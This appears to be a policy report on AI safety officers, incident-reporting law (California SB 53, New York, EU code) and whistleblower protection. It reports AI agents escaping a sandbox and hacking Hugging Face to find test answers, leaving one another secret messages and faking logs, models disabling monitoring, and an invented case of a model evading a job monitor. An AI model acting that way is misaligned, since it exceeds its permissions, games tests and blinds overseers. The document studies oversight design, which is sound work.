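| Breach of the developer's safety framework | Clear for deadlines and required tests, unclear where the framework calls for judgement | Write vague rules, or change them before release | Dangers outside the framework |
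| Crossed capability threshold | Clear if a test score defines it | Choose an easier test, or reject the result as unrealistic | Abilities that are dangerous only in combination |
| Actual incident | Usually clear once harm is visible | Avoid looking for harm, or call it an ordinary fault | Every danger before it causes harm |
| Evidence withheld from the officer | Clear if she asked for it in writing | Never run or record the test | Dangers that the company discusses openly |
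| Overruled objection | Clear if management must answer in writing | Delay the answer, or press her to withdraw | Dangers to which nobody objects |
| Reasonable belief in serious danger | Unclear | Avoid learning enough to form a belief | Dangers that nobody recognises |

A breach of the safety framework is the trigger most like a fall in the solvency ratio, because the developer wrote the rule in advance. But some breaches are trivial, such as Anthropic finishing evaluations three days late, so only breaches that could increase the danger should trigger a report. Buhl and colleagues argue that compliance proves safety only if the developer can also justify the framework itself. In the pathogen case, management would deny that there had been a breach.

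The same dispute would arise over a capability threshold. A threshold could also miss two moderate abilities, such as writing convincing emails and finding software flaws, that together make an attack much easier. A better rule would require a report when the company can no longer rule out a dangerous capability using tests it chose beforehand. Germany has a similar rule for actuaries, who must tell the supervisor when they see that they might have to refuse their certificate. Under such a rule for AI companies, Anthropic's officer would probably have had to report Opus 4.6, even if the company was right that the model had not crossed the threshold. An outside evaluator's refusal to give an assessment could also trigger a report. The main risk is that companies would avoid reporting by choosing tests so hard that no model was likely to pass them.

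An actual incident is harder to dispute, although much depends on how the law defines one. Incident reports also help build the loss history that AI lacks. But if an incident were the only trigger for a safety officer's report, the report would come too late. The pathogen result would not trigger a report until someone had used the model's answers, and by then the authority would be investigating a possible attack.

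Withheld evidence is a useful trigger because the officer need not know whether the model is dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. An officer inside the company is more likely to notice that a result is missing or that a summary is milder than the original data. She could request the evidence in writing, and a refusal or missed deadline would trigger the duty to report. The deadline should allow for innocent delays, such as a test that takes longer than expected. The company could still avoid creating unfavorable evidence by not testing, so she would also need the power to order a test.

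An overruled objection fits the pathogen case best. The officer and the chief executive disagree about the model, but they agree that she objected and that he refused to delay the release, so the authority can read both letters without first deciding who is right. Some developers already have part of the necessary paperwork. For Opus 4.6, an internal team at Anthropic independently reviewed and criticised the capability report before the company made its decision.

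Management might never formally overrule the officer, so silence after a fixed number of days should count as a refusal. How well this trigger works also depends on the officer. An anxious one could object to every release and add to the false alarms, while one close to the chief executive might never object. The law could reduce the second problem by also counting a tester's written objection. Even then, the trigger would miss a danger that nobody at the company had noticed.

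Reasonable belief in serious danger covers the widest range of cases, including new dangers that no framework mentions. But it is hard to decide what was reasonable when competent experts can disagree so widely. This standard is therefore better suited to protecting an officer who reports than to punishing one who stays silent. Penalties for silence are better tied to recorded events, such as a refused request for evidence or an overruled objection.

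## What AI laws require to be reported, and by whom

California, New York and the EU all require companies that develop AI to report serious incidents, usually only after harm has occurred. None of them requires an individual officer to report a dangerous model, but some of their rules include parts of a safety officer's role. California makes large developers pass staff concerns to their directors, and an EU code of practice calls for a senior executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products.

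| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who reports an incident | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
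| Board access | Directors receive staff concerns at least quarterly | None | A board committee or similar body oversees risk |
| Warn-first duty | None | None, but state whistleblower law usually protects only people who warned their employer first | None |
| Officer's duty to report | None | None | None |

### What California makes companies report

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

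1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

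The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The result in the pathogen case fits none of these definitions because the model has not hurt or deceived anyone. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

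The company would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, with a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A materially false or misleading statement can cost it up to $1 million, but a statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The company writes the summary, and the research lead honestly thinks the test was unrealistic, so a summary that left out the safety officer's objection might well be legal.

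Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries could reveal problems that arise before a release, but they would not have to include the pathogen result, because it is about what the public could do with the model.

### Staff concerns and the directors

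SB 53 comes closest to providing board access through its internal reporting channel. A large developer must let certain employees anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with the company's officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

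A chief executive can no longer lawfully keep such a concern from the board indefinitely. Most of the developers' own frameworks did not guarantee this in 2025. The employee can also use the monthly updates to see whether anyone is dealing with the problem and to judge when to go outside the company.

It is still much weaker than the access a safety officer needs. A quarterly report would often come too late, which is also a problem with the American bank rule. Executives and directors both receive the reports, and nobody has a right to explain a concern to the directors in private. The law doesn't specify whether directors must see the employee's own words or only a summary. The $1 million fine covers missing incident reports and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not a failure to brief the directors.

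### Whom California protects

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety officer would clearly qualify, and the tester in the pathogen case probably would. A researcher who came across the same danger while working on something else might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that researcher for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

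A covered employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up.

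However, the new protection depends on whom she tells. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. Cal OES is not on the list, even though it receives the companies' incident reports. An officer who sent the pathogen result to Cal OES might therefore lose this protection.

Cal OES might not read the officer's report anyway. The law requires it to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. The web page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists two kinds of submission, critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, and the officer's warning would be neither.

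Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025 the bill covered "employees and contractors" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Over successive versions, legislators narrowed "employee" to "covered employee" and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

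SB 53 gives the safety officer a right to report dangers that break no law and a good chance of winning a retaliation case, so "illusion" is too strong a word for that protection, though it is fairer for people outside the covered group. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer might be able to bring some contractors within the law, but note that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. A developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the developer's board or a regulator.

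Ganz and Koch also object to how the law divides responsibility. Until harm has occurred, a developer does not have to report the specifics of a risk or update its assessment when it discovers a new risk. Employees must therefore decide whether to risk their careers by reporting the danger themselves. A personal duty would require one well-protected officer to report it, so her colleagues would face that decision less often.

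### When raising concerns is the job

American courts have sometimes refused to protect employees who raised a concern as part of their job ("duty speech"). In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a personnel director whose company fired her after she warned that it might be breaking overtime law. The court reasoned that she had only been doing her job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

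An escalation duty makes this problem worse because it turns every warning from the safety officer into duty speech, meaning speech that is part of her job. If the company dismissed her for reporting, her legal duty to report could then weaken her case.

California law largely protects AI safety staff who report risks as part of their job. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees whether or not disclosing the information is part of their job. SB 53 does not repeat those words, but it protects only people whose job is to deal with AI safety risks, so a court could hardly deny them protection because reporting those risks was part of their job. A federal law would need wording similar to section 1102.5. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects disclosures that federal employees make as part of their job, but requires extra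 proof from those whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing.

Even with the right wording, a company could claim that it dismissed the officer for doing her job badly, for example by raising too many false alarms. California's rule on the burden of proof would make that claim hard to defend without good records. A weaker rule might require the officer to prove that each of her warnings was reasonable.

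### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

That older law is in some ways better suited to AI than SB 53. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. It also protects reports that people make as part of their job duties.

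Section 740 also has something close to a warn-first rule. An employee who reports to a public body is normally protected only if she first made a good-faith effort to tell her employer and gave it a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. A safety officer would need similar exceptions. But section 740 sets no deadline for the employer and does not require employees to report problems.

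The New York Department of Financial Services, which will receive AI incident reports, already requires banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer under its cybersecurity rules. This officer must report to the board in writing at least once a year and raise significant problems promptly. The officer and the company's highest-ranking executive must also sign an annual statement to the department on whether the company complied with the rules. New York could extend this arrangement to AI developers without creating a new kind of role, but the officer would still have no duty to report when management ignores a warning.

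Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, a Cal OES official described the laws in both states as very similar to SB 53, according to a CalMatters transcript. A law built on that model requires the company to report but creates no duty for an officer.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

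The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers should report serious incidents, and they can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Most large Western developers signed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

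Under the code, the AI Office would also learn of the pathogen result even if no incident had occurred. Before releasing a model, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office could then question the research lead's view that the test was unrealistic. But management writes the report, so the AI Office might not learn that the safety officer had objected.

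The code says a developer should divide responsibility for risk in a way much like the three lines model. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk. Executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer to oversee its safety framework would fit this last rule badly.

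This executive is the closest equivalent to a safety officer in any of these laws or codes. The code makes the role independent of the product teams and calls for the company to give it enough resources. It does not provide for private sessions with directors or job security, and the company, rather than the executive, makes the incident reports.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous whistleblowing channel in November 2025 that lets it ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the European channel if the United States has no expert alternative. Those insiders would be taking a risk, because European law may offer little protection to a tester dismissed in San Francisco, and SB 53 does not list foreign authorities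 among those an employee can safely tell.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

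GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. In California, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the loss was apparently far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident meets the fourth definition. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That could count as deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did.

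METR published its findings more than two weeks after Snow spoke. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the faked logs may still have met the fourth definition. A safety officer with her own duty to report would at least have had to send the state the logs and ask whether they did.

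Her duty could have mattered more before the attack. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow said it had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the breach but had not fixed the problem in time. Suppose the officer had warned management on 31 May and the law had given it two weeks to respond. If the problem had remained, she would have reported it to an authority in mid-June, about four weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

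That timeline is optimistic. Somebody had to tell the officer about the activity, and she had to see that it was serious. Managers were apparently trying to correct it, so under Canada's rule for actuaries she might have decided they were taking suitable action and told nobody outside the company. A fixed reporting deadline would have prevented that delay, but the authority would still have needed to understand the report. California had no power to halt the tests, but it could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem and warned any companies OpenAI's agents might target.

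The duty would also have helped after the incident, because an officer's dated warnings would have shown an authority what management knew and when, without depending on terms OpenAI had negotiated with outside investigators. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited those investigators to an 18-day period from late June. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the incident.

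### The Medicare case

The main issue in the second case is how quickly OpenAI reported. In August 2026 it learned of unauthorised access involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later, depending on when in August it found out.

California's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and unauthorised access alone does not qualify. If the deadline did apply, it would have passed if OpenAI had known of the access before 26 August. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that deadline would have passed even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August. Australia's data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to notify, but it can't report an intrusion it has not noticed.

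If a safety officer had heard about the access on the same day as the company and had given management one week to tell the Australians, her external report would have come between three and thirty-three days before OpenAI's notice. The company may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but it should still have sent a short first report, with details to follow, because only the Australian government could secure its own systems.

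The case also raises the question of which authority should receive the report. An officer in San Francisco would naturally report to California or the federal government. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A law creating a safety officer should therefore let her tell the victim directly, or require the authority that receives her report to do so within a day or two.

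### Can the authorities use what they receive?

Cal OES sends SB 53 reports to its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Seven months after the law took effect, Snow told legislators that the centre was still working out procedures for serious AI reports. When a legislator asked whether the portal had received any, he described working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

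A cybersecurity centre is a reasonable place to send a report about hacking, but it would probably have to find a biologist to assess the pathogen result, and it would need access to the model to repeat the test. SB 53 does allow employees to tell the Attorney General, who has mainly legal staff, although Ganz and Koch report that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. They also cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative that found distrust of government among insiders, but Koch founded that organisation and their article does not give the number of respondents.

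*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report listed under Ziosi (2026), supports SB 53's general approach but concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. Its contributors' later jobs illustrate the competition for staff. One has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The EU's AI Office is better equipped because it has technical staff and can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, although its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models dates only from August 2026. Britain has the opposite problem from California. Its AI Security Institute has experienced researchers who test unreleased models, but it has no legal power to stop a release. A safety officer's report would do the most good at an authority with both technical expertise and that legal power.

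From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on the reports from employees, both without identifying details. These will give some evidence of how California's system is working, but the figures will be hard to interpret if very few incidents qualify for reporting. They would be more useful if the state included near misses, as GovAI recommends. GovAI also recommends that the rules cover models during training, testing and internal use, and proposes trying out protection from penalties for companies that report early and candidly.

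### Proposals for stronger laws

California came closer to naming a responsible person in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and to send the Attorney General an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier version required these statements to be made under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that penalty after the industry objected. The bill would not have required the signatory to report that management had ignored a danger.

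SB 1047 would also have given companies 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

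CalMatters reports that the recommendations Newsom's administration published in November 2026 would extend whistleblower protection, widen the range of incidents companies must report, and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed outside bodies would test models and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

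The shutdown power would make an officer's report much more valuable, because an authority could act on it before a release or during a dangerous test. Outside testers would give the state a second source, but they cannot fully replace the officer. A METR employee told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that hire them. Auditors may also never hear about an argument between the safety officer and the chief executive. The recommendations described in these reports do not include a personal duty for any officer.

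None of this is law yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), citing a statement by Newsom's office, reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January.

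Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The second ground suits the pathogen case because the tester would not have to show that the release was illegal. It also depends on how management responds, much as a warn-first duty does. The bill would not require anyone to report these problems.

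Anthropic's draft legislation, so far only a company's proposal, includes a compliance officer whom an authority could question. A legislature could later add a duty to report.

Britain's general whistleblower law already protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, provided that disclosure is in the public interest. The pathogen result could qualify even if no law was broken. The practical difficulty is finding the right authority. Outside the company, the simplest way for workers to get protection is to tell a regulator on an official list, but in 2025 that list did not include the AI Security Institute. *Guardrails for growth*, published by a parliamentary committee in November 2026, makes recommendations that do not bind the government. Adding the institute to the list would be a simple first step, and would send reports to people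 who could repeat the pathogen test.

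## A worked design for an AI developer, with its objections and rivals

No published proposal seems to join all three duties. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closest. It would require each large developer to name an officer to maintain and implement its safety framework. It would also require companies to report safety incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers who disclose violations. Either kind of report could lead the government to examine the company. But the officer's job is to run the framework, and the reports would come from the company or from whistleblowers who choose to make them.

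Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future*, a British proposal, would give the leadership team a board-level member accountable for due diligence on AI and ethics. This would bring the subject to the directors, but it would not create a duty to tell anyone outside the company. The following design is therefore a reconstruction.

### Eight clauses

| Clause | Rule | Precedent | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
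| Appointment and removal | Independent directors appoint the officer for four years and can remove her only for cause; both sides send the authority their reasons | US fund compliance officers, Canadian actuaries | The authority vets her, since no profession does; nobody whose pay depends on a release can hold the post |
| Access to evidence | She can read any test record, question any employee and order a test | Canadian actuaries | She needs a computing budget and access to models that only employees use |
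| Board sessions | Independent directors meet her alone every quarter, and within three working days if she asks | US fund compliance officers | A yearly meeting is too rare when models change every few months |
| Written warning | She writes to the chief executive, copies the directors the same day and names the step she wants | Canadian actuaries | The warning has enough detail for someone else to repeat the test |
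| Deadline | The company has seven days, or less if harm could come sooner | US auditors' one-day limits | The period starts with the warning and ends early enough for the authority to act before a release |
| External report | She reports within one working day if the company has not taken the step, or has refused her evidence | Canadian actuaries, US nuclear directors | The trigger is an unmet objection, because nobody can measure the risk reliably |
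| Immunity | No confidentiality rule stops her report or what staff tell her | UK money-laundering law | It covers dangers that break no law, if she uses the authority's secure channel |
| Record-keeping | The company keeps all relevant records from the moment of the warning | Australian actuaries' working papers | It must also keep the exact model version, because retraining can erase the evidence |

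The time limits are judgements, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. It matters more that management and the board share one deadline. In the pathogen case, the officer waited first for management and then for the directors. If each had a week, one after the other, a warning could take two weeks to reach the authority. Under this design, the directors get their copy on the first day and can act at any time during the seven days.

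The officer's warning names a specific step she asks the company to take. This addresses a weakness in the Canadian rule, which leaves the actuary to decide whether the company is taking suitable action. For example, the officer might ask the company to stop using a model until somebody has tested a repair. At the deadline, she must report unless the company has taken the step or persuaded her in writing to accept something else.

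The four-year term follows advice from two members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) recommend that AI companies set up outside bodies with irrevocable funding and fixed terms, whose members the company can remove only for cause. They note that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms. A safety officer on a one-year term would always be close to seeking reappointment. For the same reason, the company should not be able to cut her budget while a warning is open.

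She still has no power to stop a release. She is liable for concealing evidence, and the chief executive is liable for knowingly ignoring a serious warning.

### An invented case: fourteen missing log entries

Suppose a developer uses a new model to run experiments on its own computers. The model starts about 9,000 jobs a month, and a separate monitoring program should record every one. A tester compares February's billing records with the monitoring log and finds 14 jobs missing from the log. Such behaviour is plausible. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

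| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who knows | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The tester tells the officer about the 14 jobs | Tester, officer | He tells only the research lead |
| Tuesday 2 March | The officer requests the model's written reasoning for those jobs | Also the research lead | The company never saved it |
| Thursday 4 March | In three cases the model had noted that monitoring might block the job. The officer sends her warning and asks the company to stop the model starting jobs | Also the chief executive and all directors | She waits until she is certain |
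| Friday 5 March | The chief executive blames an old script that switches off recording, and keeps the model running | The same people | He promises a review and gives no clear answer |
| Monday 8 March | Six independent directors hear the officer alone, then the research lead, and split three to three | The same people | The directors postpone a decision |
| Wednesday 10 March | Engineers repair the monitoring program, and the chief executive calls the matter closed | Also the engineers | The officer accepts an untested repair |
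| Thursday 11 March | The deadline passes with the model still starting jobs | The same people | The directors ask her for another week |
| Friday 12 March | She sends her external report | Also the authority | Nobody there reads it before Monday |
| 15 to 19 March | The authority's engineers test the saved model at the company's office | Also those engineers | They run too few tests |

Management has a reasonable case. An engineer may well have written such a script to save time, and a model that copied it would leave the same gaps in the log without intending anything. The three notes about monitoring suggest intent, but a model can mention an obstacle without planning to avoid it. Sensible directors could disagree about this.

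A tied vote normally leaves things as they are, so the model keeps running. The directors have not rejected the officer's warning, so if she could report only after a rejection, she might wait indefinitely. Under the single deadline, a tie has the same effect as a refusal.

The repair on 10 March is a stronger reason to stop escalating, but it is not enough. It closes one gap without showing whether the model would look for another, and the officer had asked for a suspension until somebody tested the repair. If the engineers had let her test it overnight and the results were good, she could have accepted the repair in writing, and no authority would have heard of the problem.

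The authority could also get the wrong answer. Fourteen jobs in 9,000 is a rate of about 0.16%. If its engineers watched the model start 200 ordinary jobs, they would have a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even if the model were still avoiding the monitor at the same rate. They would need to watch more than 1,900 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could get an answer faster if they started by rerunning the 14 recorded jobs under the same conditions, which is possible only if the company kept the model version and the logs.

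If they found evasion, the authority would need power to act. ARI's blueprint would let senior federal officials halt a model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An order issued at 5 p.m. on Friday 19 March would expire at 5 p.m. on Monday. A court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and 14 unrecorded jobs would probably not meet that standard. A full examination of the company would be easier to justify.

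In this case the authority hears of the problem eleven days after the tester finds it. Under California's SB 53 the company would probably never report it, because it would first have to conclude that its own model had deceived it. The authority's engineers may decide that the old script explains everything. If so, the officer will have used up a week of her colleagues' work and some goodwill, but she will have broken no rule.

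### Objections to the office

Staff who know that the officer must report may tell her less or avoid writing down worrying results. Events at OpenAI have made this fear more concrete. On 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security officers asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. One of them, Jasmine Wang, worried that employees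 would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

The immunity clause might not have helped them, because it would not cover messages to an outsider whom the authority had not approved. But it would give other employees one person inside the company they could safely talk to. The officer could also read automatic logs, which would still record activity if staff avoided email. Managers could still settle matters in conversation, which no rule on records would cover.

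The design also depends too much on one officer. She may be ill when an urgent concern arises, so she needs a deputy with the same rights. A worse problem arises if she becomes too close to management and suppresses the concerns that staff bring to her. The tester can go to the authority himself, which gives some protection, but only if he knows that she has done nothing.

A quarterly list to the authority of every concern she had closed, with the reasons, would be an easy extra safeguard. Suppose she closes 60 concerns a year and five of them deserved a warning. If the authority picked ten at random and investigated them properly, it would have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the five, and she would not know in advance which concerns it would pick.

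The office may give false comfort as well. Directors may take the officer's silence as proof that the models are safe, when it may mean only that nobody has noticed a problem. She can reduce this danger by telling them each quarter what she has not examined. A company could also cite its officer when arguing against tougher regulation, and this danger will remain because any safeguard can be used that way.

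Developers have reason to worry about leaks from the authority. Even when Anthropic gave outside evaluators wide access, it withheld the architecture (internal design) of its models because it might leak. In most cases, including the missing log entries, the officer could describe what the model did without describing its architecture. But sometimes the architecture itself is dangerous. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about possible new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. An officer must be able to report such a concern, and the authority's staff could read the details at the company's office.

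An authority may also lack the expertise to judge what it receives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that governments have yet to build most of what OpenAI's proposals for federal law would need to work, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out assessments. A weak authority might overreact too. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A precise report from someone who knows where to look would make an authority's job easier, but a country would get little from the external report until it had a capable authority.

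Competitors without such an officer may gain time. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* treats competition as the central problem, because a company that spends longer on safety releases later and may lose customers and investors. It quotes Anthropic's explanation for dropping a safety guarantee, which was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

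The duty should add little delay on average. Suppose a developer releases a major model every 110 days, and one release in ten leads to a dispute that delays it by two weeks. The average delay is 1.4 days per release. But the full two weeks would fall on one contested model, perhaps just as a competitor was about to release its own. A national law would remove this disadvantage among companies in the same country. ARI would cover developers that use at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. It would not bind a competitor abroad with no business in the country, so governments would have to accept some risk of falling behind or negotiate similar duties elsewhere.

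### What the alternatives see, and who pays

Developers and legislators are already trying or considering four other ways to bring outside scrutiny to safety decisions.

| Alternative | What it sees | How fast | Who pays | Does it need an officer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Days, if they stay permanently | The developer supplies equipment and office space; other funding varies | They can find a danger without her, but someone must be obliged to report it |
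| Independent auditors | The systems, records and decisions in the audit's scope | At each review, or sooner with continuous monitoring | Usually the developer | Yes, for problems between reviews |
| Industry body | Mainly what member companies report | Depends on its reporting rules | Member companies | Yes, for what companies leave out |
| Mandatory insurance | What the insurer asks for when it sets the price | At renewal or before a training run | The developer, through premiums | Yes, for what the company does not disclose |

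### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would do the same (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this access. Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier, during development. The behaviour in the invented case also arose before release, since the public has never used the model.

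Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

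Other evaluators get less access. The non-profit SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a level between these two for evaluators who would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. It says it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the current review.

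OpenAI's version is narrower. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will put a team of six in the company for four months to check several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to work against the company during internal use, which is close to the dispute in the invented case. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only employees use.

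Zvi credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators when nobody had forced it to, but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls these initial assessments and hopes to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

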